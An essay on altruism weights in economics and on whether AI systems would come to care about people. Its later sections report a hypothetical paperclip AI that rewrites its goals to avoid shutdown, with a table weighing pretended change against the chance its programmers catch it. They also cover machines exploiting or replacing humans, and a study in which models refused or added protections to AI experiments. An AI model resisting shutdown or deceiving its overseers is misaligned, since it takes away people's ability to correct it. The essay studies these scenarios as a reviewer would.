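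The table shows what each agent would do, assuming that the third design starts by caring about everyone equally.

| Design | Pays the mugger? | Gives the stranger 10 units at a cost of 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about its own perceptions | No | No |
| Cares about one described individual | Yes | No |
| Starts by caring about everyone, then narrows | No | No |
| Third design, returned to its first values | Yes | Yes |

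The second row shows that an agent can be updateless and still be an egoist. It pays the mugger because the individual it cares about would have received the $10,000, but the stranger isn't that individual in any possible case. The last row leads to benevolence only because the agent cared about everyone from the start. Dai doesn't claim that humans started that way, and leaves open whether we should freeze our selfish values, return to earlier ones, or keep making decisions in a way that looks irrational.

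One commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?* objected that a selfish person's values can refer to whoever holds them without describing her, much as the instruction "read the tenth file" picks out different data on different computers. This explains how someone can be selfish from birth, but her choice depends on how we state her aim. If Anna's aim is the welfare of whoever she turns out to be, then an updateless Anna has to consider how likely she was to be the stranger, and may give. If her aim is the welfare of Anna specifically, she will keep the 3 units even if she has forgotten her own name.

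## Utility functions that contain other agents' welfare

Even an updateless egoist may keep her 3 units, because she cares only about her own welfare. Suppose instead that Anna and Ben already care about each other, whether through reason, habit or upbringing. Economists represent this with a utility function that combines a person's private welfare with their concern for others. Each person maximizes this total utility. Anna might care about Ben's private welfare or about his total utility, and the difference matters most when people care about others almost as much as themselves.

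### Caring about welfare and caring about utility

Francis Edgeworth proposed the simpler arrangement in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He multiplied the other person's welfare by a "coefficient of effective sympathy", which is 0 for an egoist and 1 for a utilitarian. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are Anna's and Ben's private welfare and *a* is the coefficient, Anna's total utility is

*U*₁ = *w*₁ + *aw*₂

Here *a* is Ben's welfare weight. When *a* is 1 for both agents, they both maximize *w*₁ + *w*₂, so they rank all outcomes the same way.

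The economist Gary Becker instead put the other person's utility into the altruist's utility function. As Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism*, the altruist then wants for the beneficiary whatever the beneficiary wants for himself. This approach leaves out the parent who wants a child to have what is good for him rather than what he asks for.

If Anna and Ben both care in Becker's way, her utility depends on his, which depends on hers. We can still solve for it.

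1. Start with *U*₁ = *w*₁ + *aU*₂ and *U*₂ = *w*₂ + *aU*₁.
2. Replace *U*₂ in the first equation: *U*₁ = *w*₁ + *aw*₂ + *a*²*U*₁.
3. Collect the terms in *U*₁: (1 − *a*²)*U*₁ = *w*₁ + *aw*₂.
4. Divide: *U*₁ = (*w*₁ + *aw*₂)/(1 − *a*²).

When *a* is 0.5, Anna's utility is (*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂)/0.75. Dividing by 0.75 scales the utility of every option by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one she prefers. Ben's effective weight in her choices is therefore 0.5, as it would be under Edgeworth's arrangement. The division accounts for the feedback between their feelings. Anna is pleased that Ben is doing well, he is pleased that she is pleased, and so on, with each full round *a*² times as large as the one before.

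The table shows what happens to both utilities if Anna gives up 3 units so that Ben gains 10.

| *a* | Change in Anna's utility | Change in Ben's utility | Anna's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.0 | +9.8 | keep |
| 0.5 | +2.7 | +11.3 | give |
| 0.9 | +31.6 | +38.4 | give |
| 0.99 | +346.7 | +353.3 | give |
| 1 | no solution | no solution | none |

When *a* is 1, the feedback between the two utilities never diminishes. The equations become *U*₁ = *w*₁ + *U*₂ and *U*₂ = *w*₂ + *U*₁. Adding them gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 0, so no finite utilities satisfy both equations unless the two people's private welfare cancels out exactly. If *a* is greater than 1, the formula gives finite utilities again, but with the sign reversed, so Anna would seem to want them both to be miserable.

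The problem comes from mutual concern. If Anna puts weight *a* on Ben's utility and he puts weight *b* on hers, her utility is (*w*₁ + *aw*₂)/(1 − *ab*). She can therefore give him equal weight (*a* = 1) as long as he gives her less (*b* < 1).

Under Becker's arrangement, loving an unhappy person more can also make both people unhappier, as Douglas Bernheim and Oded Stark pointed out in 1988. Suppose that Anna's private welfare is 2, Ben's is −4, and *b*, the weight Ben gives Anna's utility, is 0.5. If Anna doesn't care about Ben, her utility is 2 and his is −3. If their private welfare stays the same but she comes to care about him with a coefficient of 0.5, her utility falls to 0 and his falls to −4, because his depends partly on hers.

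### Larger groups

Suppose now that *n* people each care about everyone else's total utility with the same coefficient *a*. Solving the equations in the same way shows that a finite, well-behaved solution exists only if

(*n* − 1)*a* < 1

and that the effective weight each person gives to anyone else is

*a* / (1 − (*n* − 2)*a*)

For Anna and ten other people, *n* is 11 and *a* must stay below 0.1.

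| *a* | Effective weight for each other person |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 1/11 (about 0.091) | 0.5 |
| 0.099 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | no solution |

The effective weight rises very steeply and approaches 1 only as *a* approaches its limit of 1/(*n* − 1), where the equations break down. In a group of any size, the weight is 0.5 when *a* is 1/*n*. Among eight billion people, 1/*n* and 1/(*n* − 1) are almost identical, so a tiny increase in how much people care would take *a* from the value that gives half weight to the limit.

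Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, asks when such equations determine a single utility function for each person. He shows that we can study the well-behaved cases using matrices with a dominant diagonal. Roughly, this means that each person's coefficient on their own utility, which is 1, must exceed the sum of their coefficients on everyone else's, though we may first have to rescale the units in which we measure people's utility. If everyone's coefficients on others' utility equal *a*, the condition is (*n* − 1)*a* < 1.

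Bergstrom extends the method to infinitely many people, so it can be used to study concern between generations. If each parent cares about her child's total utility with a coefficient of 0.5 and nobody cares about their ancestors, then a parent gives her child's private welfare a weight of 0.5, her grandchild's 0.25 and her great-grandchild's 0.125. She discounts remote descendants without deciding to, because she cares about them only through her child.

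None of these difficulties arise if people care directly about each other's private welfare. Everyone can then give everyone else a weight of exactly 1, however many people there are. Rational benevolence requires this kind of concern, since it is a principle about gains in welfare, and Anna can follow it without sharing other people's concerns.

### Egoists who depend on an altruist

An altruist's concern for others can improve the behaviour of selfish people. In Becker's model, as Friedman sets it out, an altruist shares her income with a selfish beneficiary. Suppose that Anna earns 100, Ben earns 20, and she always gives him enough to leave him with a third of their combined income, which is 40. If Ben did something that cost him 10 and earned Anna 20, their combined income would rise from 120 to 130 and his third would rise to about 43.3, so it pays him to do it.

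Ben therefore treats a unit of Anna's income as if it were worth as much as a unit of his own, even though he doesn't care about her. She doesn't need to know what he did, because she responds only to their incomes. Becker's "Rotten Kid Theorem" applies the same reasoning to a boy who would enjoy kicking his sister. If the kick would hurt her more than it would please him, measured in money, their parent's later adjustments will leave him worse off than if he hadn't kicked her.

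This comes closer to producing equal treatment than most arguments from self-interest, even when no one is watching. But it works only while the altruist is making transfers and can adjust them, and it covers only the altruist and her beneficiaries. It can also fail when beneficiaries can influence how much help they will need. If Anna will always rescue Ben from poverty, he may spend everything now and be poor later.

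### When concern lowers the total

In *When Altruism Lowers Total Welfare* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2006), Kenneth Corts argued that total welfare can fall as people care more about each other, for two reasons. Altruists can face coordination problems that selfish people don't have. Even without such problems, people who care somewhat about others, but more about themselves, can produce a lower total than selfish people would.

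A dull party illustrates the coordination problem. Anna and Ben would each rather go home, and each must decide without consulting the other. In each cell, Anna's private welfare is listed before Ben's.

| | Ben leaves | Ben stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna leaves** | 5, 5 | 4, 1 |
| **Anna stays** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

An egoist goes home whatever the other person does, so two egoists both leave and get 10 units between them. Now suppose that Anna and Ben care about each other, and each expects the other to stay. Leaving would gain Anna 1 unit and lose Ben 2, so she stays if she gives his welfare more than half the weight she gives her own. Ben stays for the same reason. They get 6 units between them, and neither can improve on this by leaving alone. This can happen even if each gives the other's welfare the same weight as their own. Talking would help them agree to leave, which egoists would do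 without talking.

Partial concern can do harm even when there is only one stable outcome. Suppose Anna can guarantee Ben's debts, and Ben can be careful or reckless with money.

| | Ben is careful | Ben is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **No guarantee** | 10, 6 | 10, 0 |
| **Guarantee** | 9, 8 | 3, 12 |

If both are egoists, Anna offers no guarantee and Ben is careful, for a total of 16. If both give the other a weight of 0.6, Anna prefers to offer the guarantee whatever Ben does. Once he has it, Ben gains 4 units by being reckless and Anna loses 6. He counts her loss as only 3.6, so he is reckless, and the total drops to 15. With a weight of 1, he would count her loss in full and be careful, and the total would be 17.

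| Weight each gives the other | What happens | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no guarantee, careful | 16 |
| 0.6 | guarantee, reckless | 15 |
| 1 | guarantee, careful | 17 |

James Buchanan called a similar predicament the Samaritan's dilemma. Anna's concern for Ben exposes her to his choices, and he doesn't care enough to choose well. So if we could derive a weight of 0.6 on others' welfare, that weight would not necessarily achieve 60% of what equal weight achieves.

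A fixed fraction is one way to describe people whose concern for others is limited. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, in *The Value of Limited Altruism*, suggest that we capture those limits better by maximizing the appropriate value function while keeping some people's utilities above a minimum. For example, Anna might count everyone's utility equally but refuse to let her own fall below 5 units.

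Concern for others can also weaken a useful threat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ben had a reason to cooperate because he feared that Anna would otherwise defect forever. But if Anna gives his welfare a weight above 1/4, she prefers to cooperate even when he defects. A selfish Ben who knows this can ignore the threat of permanent defection, and Anna would need a more elaborate threat to keep him cooperating.

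### Altruism in a market

In Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, two people each choose the price they would ask as seller and the most they would pay as buyer, before they learn which role they will have. They trade only if the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's price.

Suppose the item costs the seller 4 and is worth 10 to the buyer, so a trade creates 6 units. Two egoists can still fail to trade if each asks 20 as a seller and will pay nothing as a buyer, because neither can gain by changing their own numbers. A seller who cut her price to 0 would lose 4, and a buyer who agreed to pay 20 would lose 10. An altruistic seller would give the item away if she weighted the buyer's 10 units at more than 0.4, because they would then outweigh her loss of 4. At or below that weight, the deadlock can continue.

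Rivero-Wildemauwe compares altruists with people who have the preferences Alger and Weibull described, and who give some weight to how they would fare if the other person acted as they do. Such a person imagines trading with herself. If she asks 20 as a seller but would pay 0 as a buyer, that imaginary trade fails. If she changes both numbers to 15, it succeeds, and her real trades with Ben are unaffected because he still won't pay 15 and still asks 20. Any positive weight on the imaginary trade is therefore enough to break the deadlock.

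The paper's main results concern trade with hidden information, where the seller may not know what the item is worth to the buyer, or the buyer may not know its quality. When every trade would create value, even slight concern of Alger and Weibull's kind removes the inefficiency, whereas altruists must put a relatively high weight on the other person's welfare. When low-quality items cost more to supply than they are worth, concern of Alger and Weibull's kind must also be strong.

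### Counting people twice

Someone who wants to do the most good might try adding up everyone's total utility. Suppose that Anna and Ben each give their friend Cleo's private welfare a weight of 0.5, while Cleo cares only about herself. The three utilities are:

- Anna: *w*ᴬ + 0.5*w*ᶜ
- Ben: *w*ᴮ + 0.5*w*ᶜ
- Cleo: *w*ᶜ

The utility functions sum to *w*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ + 2*w*ᶜ, so Cleo's welfare counts twice. A planner maximizing this sum would give 2 units to Cleo rather than 3 to Ben, because Cleo's 2 units add 4 to the sum. A stranger with no friends would count only once. Mori traces the objection to this double counting in economics to Paul Milgrom, who argued in 1993 against including concern for others in welfare analysis, and notes that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin had discussed a similar objection.

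The distortion comes from uneven concern. People care much more about some people than about others, so adding up their utilities gives more weight to the welfare of those who receive more concern. If everyone gave everyone else the same weight *a*, each person would count 1 + (*n* − 1)*a* times, and the planner would make the same choices as if each counted once.

A defender of the sum might reply that Anna really does benefit when Cleo flourishes. If this means that Anna enjoys seeing her friend happy, the enjoyment is already part of Anna's private welfare, and a planner should count it there. Her weight of 0.5 measures how much she would give up for Cleo after allowing for that enjoyment. The reply is stronger on a desire theory that counts every satisfied desire as a benefit to the person who has it. On that theory, Cleo's success is good for Anna even if Anna never hears of it, so the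 planner isn't counting one benefit twice. But Cleo still has a larger claim on the planner than the stranger does, because she has friends.

### Whether a planner should count concern for others

A planner who ignores people's concern for others may overrule a preference that everyone shares. Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The Ethical Mirror*, instead keep this concern and require the planner to respect unanimous preferences, as Harsanyi's theorem does. They show that the planner's ranking must then closely match people's own ethical views. For instance, how much people dislike inequality among strangers tightly limits how much the planner may dislike it. If people are paternalistic about others' choices, the planner must be too.

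When the planner adds up people's utilities, ethical concern that hardly affects anyone's private choices can almost entirely determine what the planner does. Suppose that a million people each give everyone else's welfare a weight of 0.001. Each person's welfare then has a coefficient of about 1,001 in the sum, of which 1 comes from that person and 1,000 from everybody else.

Mori instead lets concern for others affect only the weights on people's private interests, because he wants society to defer to each person about outcomes that are theirs alone. For example, a passenger and her society both want her to avoid injury, but if society is more cautious than she is and makes her wear a seatbelt, it does not defer to her.

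Deferring to people protects them from interference, but it can also prevent a sacrifice that everybody wants. In an example of Mori's, applied here to the three friends, Anna gives all three equal weight. Ben gives Anna and himself a weight of 1 but Cleo only 1/8, and Cleo gives Anna and herself 1 but Ben only 1/8. Mori's rule takes the geometric mean of the weights each person receives, so society's weights are 1 for Anna and 1/2 each for Ben and Cleo. Suppose Anna could give up 11 units so that Ben and Cleo gain 10 each. All three favor this by their own weights, but the rule rejects it because, by society's weights, the gains total only 10 and Anna's loss is 11.

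| Who is judging | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | −11 + 10 + 10 = +9 | for |
| Ben | −11 + 10 + 1.25 = +0.25 | for |
| Cleo | −11 + 1.25 + 10 = +0.25 | for |
| Society (Mori's rule) | −11 + 5 + 5 = −1 | against |

All three want the change, and it would raise total welfare by 9, but society rejects it. Ben and Cleo's coolness towards each other has halved their weights, and Anna's benevolence isn't enough to restore them.

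Mori also warns that a society which takes its weights from people's feelings will inherit their prejudices. It may count members of a despised group for less, and someone with a large family for more. Eden and Piacquadio's planner seems open to a similar worry, since it has to reflect people's ethical views whatever they are. Neither procedure produces equal weights when people's own concern is unequal.

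### Kindness, envy and pride in a machine

The same questions arise for anyone designing machines to act for people, even if each person has their own. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, prove that when each machine fully shares its owner's preferences and pursues them perfectly, the owners' total welfare can still fall far short of the best possible.

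In one of their examples, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seafront road worth 2. If both take the same road, congestion costs each of them 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, they would have got 8 in total. A car that gave the other's payoff a weight above 1/3 would take the seafront road when the other was on the motorway. But if both cars took the seafront road, they would get nothing, like the couple who both stayed at the party.

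In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell considers a single machine that serves many people. He uses Edgeworth's form, in which a person's overall happiness is their own well-being plus a coefficient times someone else's. Suppose that Anna is selfish, Ben gives her well-being a weight of 0.5, and the machine maximizes the sum of their overall happiness, 1.5*w*ᴬ + *w*ᴮ. It would then give 4 units of well-being to Anna rather than 5 to Ben. Russell recognizes that such a machine may leave the kinder person with less well-being, though perhaps with more overall happiness, because he is glad that the other person is doing well. Anyone who finds this unfair has a reason to make the machine count only each person's own well-being.

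A negative coefficient represents malice. Russell is sympathetic to Harsanyi's exclusion of malice, and thinks designers may reasonably build it in, with caution. He regards envy and pride as a more common source of the same effect. If *C* is how much Anna cares about Ben, *E* is her envy when he is ahead of her, and *P* is her pride when she is ahead of him, her happiness is

*w*ᴬ + *Cw*ᴮ − *E*(*w*ᴮ − *w*ᴬ) + *P*(*w*ᴬ − *w*ᴮ)

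which rearranges to

(1 + *E* + *P*)*w*ᴬ + (*C* − *E* − *P*)*w*ᴮ

Suppose *C* is 0.3, *E* is 0.2 and *P* is 0.3. Anna's happiness is then 1.5*w*ᴬ − 0.2*w*ᴮ. She wishes Ben well, but she would give up a little of her own welfare to see him lose some of his, just as a mildly malicious person would.

If Ben is selfish and the machine adds his happiness to hers, it maximizes 1.5*w*ᴬ + 0.8*w*ᴮ. It would take 1.8 units from Ben to give Anna 1, so her envy and pride give her a larger share. A designer could make the machine ignore envy and pride, as Harsanyi would ignore malice. But many ordinary satisfactions, such as winning a race or being good at one's job, depend partly on comparison with others, and ignoring them all would leave out much of what people care about.

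Removing only envy and pride wouldn't produce equal weight either. The machine would then maximize *w*ᴬ + 1.3*w*ᴮ, which favours Ben because Anna's kindness still counts. To weigh them equally, it would have to exclude her kindness too. It couldn't do this just by watching what she chooses for herself and Ben, because her choices reveal only the ratio of −0.2 to 1.5. A woman with no envy, no pride and a slight dislike of Ben would make the same choices.

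## Artificial agents and concern for others

Russell's machine gives each person whatever weight its designers choose. If reason required equal weight and a capable machine could work this out, the designers would have less to decide. The machine might come to count everyone's gains equally without anyone programming it to, just as it might come to accept a theorem.

### The orthogonality thesis

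The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis counts against this hope. It is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent values for its own sake. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, illustrate it with a machine that cares only about how many paperclips exist. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine with general reasoning ability.) If the machine were about to turn you into paperclips because of a mathematical error, you could save yourself by pointing out the error. Otherwise, you would have to show that sparing you would lead to more paperclips.

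This thesis is compatible with rational benevolence because it is only about which agents could exist, and "intelligence" here means something close to instrumental rationality. The paperclip machine might be irrational for having its end and still be extremely good at finding means to it, and no less dangerous.

The opposing view is that intelligence and good values are harder to separate. *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a forum summary of the philosopher's essay, presents the disagreement as one between Hume and Kant. If Hume was right, a machine's values are independent of its intelligence, but if Kant was right, a more rational machine will have better values, though designers will have less control over those of a superintelligent machine. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) attributes to Kant and Michael Smith the similar view that fully rational agents converge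 on ends that largely coincide with the moral law. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) draws on Peter Singer's argument that people gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and raises the possibility that wiser machines would continue the process.

The hopeful argument has three premises:

1. Reason requires an agent to give everyone's welfare equal weight.
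2. A capable enough machine would discover this.
3. Discovering it would move the machine to act on it.

The first premise is rational benevolence itself. The second seems reasonable if the first is true, though an answer in ethics may be harder for a machine to check than a proof in mathematics. If equally capable people continue to disagree about egoism, as Crisp observes, equally capable machines might too.

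### Knowing what reason requires and acting on it

The third premise is the most doubtful. Suppose that the paperclip machine chooses whichever act it expects to produce the most paperclips, and that it comes to believe, correctly, that reason requires benevolence. It could use this belief to predict what philosophers will do, or to write an excellent book on Sidgwick and spend the proceeds on making paperclips, but the belief doesn't change how many paperclips any act would produce.

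People seem to be different. If Korsgaard is right that judgments about reasons can motivate people to go to the dentist, perhaps they can also motivate people to help a stranger. But this would depend on how human minds work, and a designer could build a machine in which such judgments have no influence on action.

A defender of Kant might answer that an agent who recognises a reason and isn't moved by it is not fully rational. That may be correct, but it makes the third premise true by definition, and the second premise becomes the doubtful one. We would then need some assurance that a machine capable enough to be dangerous would also be rational in this fuller sense, and skill at engineering, persuasion and planning doesn't provide that assurance.

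A machine may even have reason to avoid coming to care about others. *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012), an entry in a wiki on rationality and AI, discusses the change Kant described, in which a person who helps others for selfish reasons learns to value helping them for its own sake. The entry calls this change unlikely in a sufficiently powerful machine, because changing its goals would usually make it less likely to achieve its current ones. If the paperclip machine foresaw that studying ethics would make it care about people, it would expect to make fewer paperclips and might avoid the subject.

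Orthogonality also allows designers to build a machine whose final goal is to do whatever reason requires. Such a machine would satisfy the third premise, and its concern for others would then depend largely on whether the arguments for benevolence are sound. If Sidgwick was right about the dualism of practical reason, the machine would face two conflicting requirements and have no rational way to choose between them. If it accepted a bad argument for egoism, it would act on that argument.

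People might not be safe even if an artificial agent did conclude that everyone's welfare counts equally. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* describes a powerful utilitarian machine which concludes that people take up too much space and energy, and that replacing them with AIs would be the most efficient way to increase pleasure. If the resources that support a person with 10 units of welfare could instead support machines with 30 units between them, replacing the person would raise Sidgwick's sum *U* by 20. Two possible objections are that the machines may feel nothing and that killing is wrong even when it raises the total. The first depends on facts about machines that nobody has established. The second places a limit on what equal weight permits, and a machine that had reasoned only as far as equal weight would not recognise that limit.

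### Cooperation as a strategy for machines

Other writers have hoped that machines would find it in their interest to treat people well, an idea Mark Waser developed in a series of papers. In *Designing a Safe Motivational System for Intelligent Machines* (2010), he proposed giving machines a fixed highest goal that would be best for everyone, the machines included. In 2011 he proposed "rational universal benevolence", the principle that agents should cooperate while leaving everyone free to pursue their own goals. A machine could have its own goals, provided it didn't force anyone into a life they would reject.

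Despite its name, Waser's principle requires much less than Sidgwick's. If a machine in Anna's position keeps its 3 units, it leaves the stranger as free as before. The principle is closer to Gewirth's, which András Kornai applied to machines in 2014.

Waser's argument for the principle appeals openly to self-interest. In *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, the agent reasons that a rational community will punish anyone who behaves unethically, if only by refusing to help them. It therefore decides to be ethical "in order to obtain assistance, prevent interference, and most effectively achieve my goals". This is the argument from repeated dealings, applied to a machine instead of Anna, and it has the same gap because it leaves out anyone who can neither help nor harm the machine.

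In *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, Waser (2014) describes an objection to his earlier argument that any intelligence with enough foresight would see that it can disregard others only briefly before they retaliate. Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied in 2010 by asking what happens if the machine is too powerful for people to threaten. According to the JoshuaFox entry, benevolence is a useful means for a machine only while people have roughly as much power as it does. A group of powerful machines might still need one another, and so cooperate among themselves while jointly exploiting people.

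Waser thinks that many diverse minds will always outperform a single huge one, so being sociable is eventually the better strategy even for a machine that no one can threaten. But he concedes that a badly designed machine could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem, and that moral sense, rather than rationality, restrains people. He therefore wants designers to give machines something like guilt and shame that the machines could not remove. One of his unbreakable rules is that no machine should want to be without equals. This rule would preserve the balance of power that the argument from self-interest depends on.

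*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) gives a more optimistic account of unequal power. It compares a superintelligent machine to a ruler who takes a share of everything people produce and so loses income if they produce less. Suppose people would produce 100 units if the machine took a fifth, but only 10 if it took everything. It would get 20 units in the first case and 10 in the second, so it takes a fifth. The paper extends this reasoning to a machine that enslaves people, which would still have a selfish reason to avoid pointless cruelty. The machine gives no weight to people's welfare in any of these cases. Its restraint depends on needing what people make, and the paper allows that a machine might become self-sufficient.

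### A machine that rewrites its own utility function

People can acquire concern for others only slowly, but a machine might do so simply by editing its utility function. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip-making machine that does this because its programmers are thinking of switching it off.

The machine first considers promising to look after the programmers' welfare. It realises that it would break the promise once it no longer had to worry about the switch, and that they probably know this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires. It then notices that other people also have reason to fear it, and changes the function again to give equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity. These changes serve its original goal because it will make more paperclips if people leave it running.

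It may seem that the machine could do just as well by behaving kindly and keeping its old goal. Miller and colleagues answer that sometimes the change of goal is itself what other people respond to. They give three conditions under which a machine would normally want to make such a change:

- It expects the change to produce better results by its old utility function.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
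- Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the last condition. Suppose the machine would make 1,000 paperclips if left to itself and 500 if it gave people half the weight. The programmers will switch it off before it makes any unless they believe it has changed. If it only pretends to change, they catch it and switch it off with probability *c*. Pretending therefore yields 1,000 × (1 − *c*) paperclips on average, and a real change yields 500.

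| Chance of catching a pretender | Pretending | Really changing | Better for paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 500 | change |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | no difference |
| 10% | 900 | 500 | pretend |

In the story, the machine decides not to pretend because, at its current intelligence, the risk of discovery is too high. A more capable deceiver would have pretended. Gauthier's conditional cooperator faced the same choice, but a machine might be able to prove its sincerity by showing its code, which no human can do.

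A machine that has really changed its goal has final concern for people, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so. This concern lasts even once the machine has nothing to fear, which is more than most arguments from self-interest achieve. But the machine has to make the change while people can still switch it off. Miller and colleagues expect that a machine that quickly became the most powerful agent in its environment would keep its original goal. They distinguish a weak orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal and level of intelligence can go together in some environment, from a strong one, on which they can go together in any environment. Their argument challenges only the strong thesis, and they say it does not weaken the case that such machines are dangerous.

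### Whom the machine leaves out

The machine in the story gives weight to those who might switch it off, but the weights are far from equal. Suppose there are ten programmers and eight billion other people, and that one third of the machine's utility function goes to the programmers' average welfare and another third to the other people's. Each programmer then has a weight of 1/30 and each other person a weight of 1/24,000,000,000, so a programmer counts 800 million times as much as each of the other people.

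Even the concern for humanity goes further than the machine's reasons require. Infants, prisoners and people in remote villages can't reach the switch. The machine gives them weight only because it chose a description that happens to include them, or because people who can reach the switch care about them. A pet might get some weight through its owner in this way, but a wild animal that no human cares about would get none.

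Concern acquired in one bargain can also disappear in a later one. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine that form an alliance, each rewriting its utility function to weight both products equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their current values, the extra thumbtacks would make up for the loss of every paperclip, so both agree, and the original paperclip machine voluntarily ends up hating paperclips. If people's welfare took the place of paperclips, the same two steps would lead a machine from caring about people to wanting to harm them.

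The machine could guard against this by refusing any future change that would be worse by its original utility function. But a partner will then trust it less, since a machine that protects its old goals may be trying to return to them. In the story, the converted machine searches itself for a hidden program that might turn it back into a pure paperclip maximizer.

Competition would also push benevolent machines to give up concern for others. Miller and colleagues describe many machines with the same technology, each of which will die if it falls slightly behind its neighbours. Each can win allies by putting more weight in its utility function on traits that make it a good partner and less on its other goals. If the machines can't agree on a limit, the survivors put nearly all the weight on such traits. A machine that began by caring equally about everyone would have to give up most of that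 concern or lose to others that did. The machines may also adopt a little of one another's goals to strengthen their alliances. Almost every machine would then give people's welfare a small weight, which is better than none, but its size would depend on what the alliances needed, not on how much people stood to gain.

### Building in concern for others

If a machine's own reasoning can't be relied on to produce the right weights, designers can supply them. Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, call for machines that provably keep human-friendly values as they improve themselves. This addresses the danger that a machine will bargain its concern away, but designers must still decide which values to build in.

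*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* considers machines that follow the preferences a person would have if she were informed and instrumentally rational. This would correct mistakes about means but do little about unethical preferences. If Anna knows all the facts and still prefers to keep her 3 units, her machine will help her keep them.

Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, design software agents that take account of other agents' utility. The simplest version maximizes its own utility as long as every other agent would find the result acceptable. Otherwise it maximizes a shared utility, which in their examples is the product of all the agents' utilities.

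In one example, two vehicles approach a narrow stretch of road that only one can enter at a time. Vehicle A takes 20 units of time to get through and vehicle B takes 10.

| | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goes first | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B goes first | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each vehicle would rather go first, but the product of their utilities is higher if the faster one does, so A waits. Adding the utilities would also make A wait (1.9 against 1.8). Kampik and colleagues chose the product because it favours equality, so it doesn't always give equal gains equal weight. Suppose Anna has 20 units and the stranger has 100. If she gives up 3 so that he gains 10, the total rises by 7 but the product falls from 2,000 to 1,870, so an agent using the product would keep the units.

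The acceptability condition matters even more in Anna's case. Kampik and colleagues include it because most societies don't think people must accept large losses to improve someone else's position. If the agent's society thinks it acceptable to keep what one has, the simplest version of the agent will keep the 3 units, however much the stranger would gain.

Designers can also train concern into an agent through reinforcement learning. The agent tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to act in ways that bring more reward over time. To make other agents' results matter to it, the designer adds their rewards to its own. If *r*ᵢ is what agent *i* earns for itself, the designer trains it on

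*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + *w* × (the sum of *r*ⱼ over all other agents *j*)

This is Edgeworth's formula extended to many agents. If the rewards measure welfare, *w* is a welfare weight. With *w* = 1, every agent trains on the group's total reward.

Giving others' rewards a weight of 1 can make it hard for an agent to learn which actions help. Suppose an agent has 10,000 companions whose rewards vary independently from one trial to the next, each by about 1 unit. Their sum varies by about 100 units (the square root of 10,000), so the 7 units that Anna's gift adds to the total are hard to detect. The agent would have to try giving and keeping about 1,600 times each before the difference between the averages was twice as large as its typical error. A selfish agent doesn't have this problem, because its reward falls by 3 every time it gives. Designers who want equal weight in large groups therefore need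 some way to separate each agent's contribution from the other variation in the total.

The reward also has to measure the right thing. The researcher Bill Hibbard proposed teaching machines to recognise human happiness and then rewarding them for producing it. He later withdrew his proposals based on reinforcement learning, because a machine could maximise its reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will. Rewarding an agent for kind behaviour during training also doesn't determine why it behaves kindly or how it will behave in unfamiliar situations. An agent might learn to value others' welfare, or it might learn only to produce the behaviour that its trainers can see and reward. These two kinds of agent would behave differently in a case like Anna's, where nobody is checking.

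### How language models treat one another

Researchers have to use a language model's behaviour to estimate how much it cares about others, because this isn't written in its code. In an early attempt, *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans* (2024), Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues had chatbots play classic economic games. They estimated that the chatbots acted as if they were maximizing an average of their own and their partner's payoffs. A simple average counts both payoffs equally, as rational benevolence requires. But a chatbot has no use for the money in these games, so it isn't clear that it gives anything up when it shares.

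More recent work studies models that act as agents alongside other models. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) define welfare regard as a disposition to consider, for others' own sake, how one's actions might benefit or harm them. This concern is final and extends to any being that may have welfare. It is uncertain whether language models have welfare, and Cassel and colleagues take no position.

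They tested five models in seven settings. In each, one model could act with apparent regard for another. The four main settings were:

- *Manager.* The model supervises a subagent, another AI to which it has delegated a coding task, and the subagent receives hostile comments on its work. The model can comfort it or report the reviewer.
- *Coworker.* The model has filled a shared queue with its own computing jobs, so a newcomer can't run anything unless the model gives up places.
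- *Peer.* On a shared message channel, another agent writes that it is struggling with a difficult mathematical proof.
- *Researcher.* A user asks the model to build an experiment that might be bad for the AI it studies, such as giving it an impossible task. The model can voice concern, refuse or add protections.

Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, showed apparent regard 38% of the time on average across the settings. The other four models did so between 27% and 32% of the time.

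| Model | Overall rank | What it did more than the others |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | comforted subagents; protected experimental subjects |
| Kimi K3 | 2 | comforted struggling peers |
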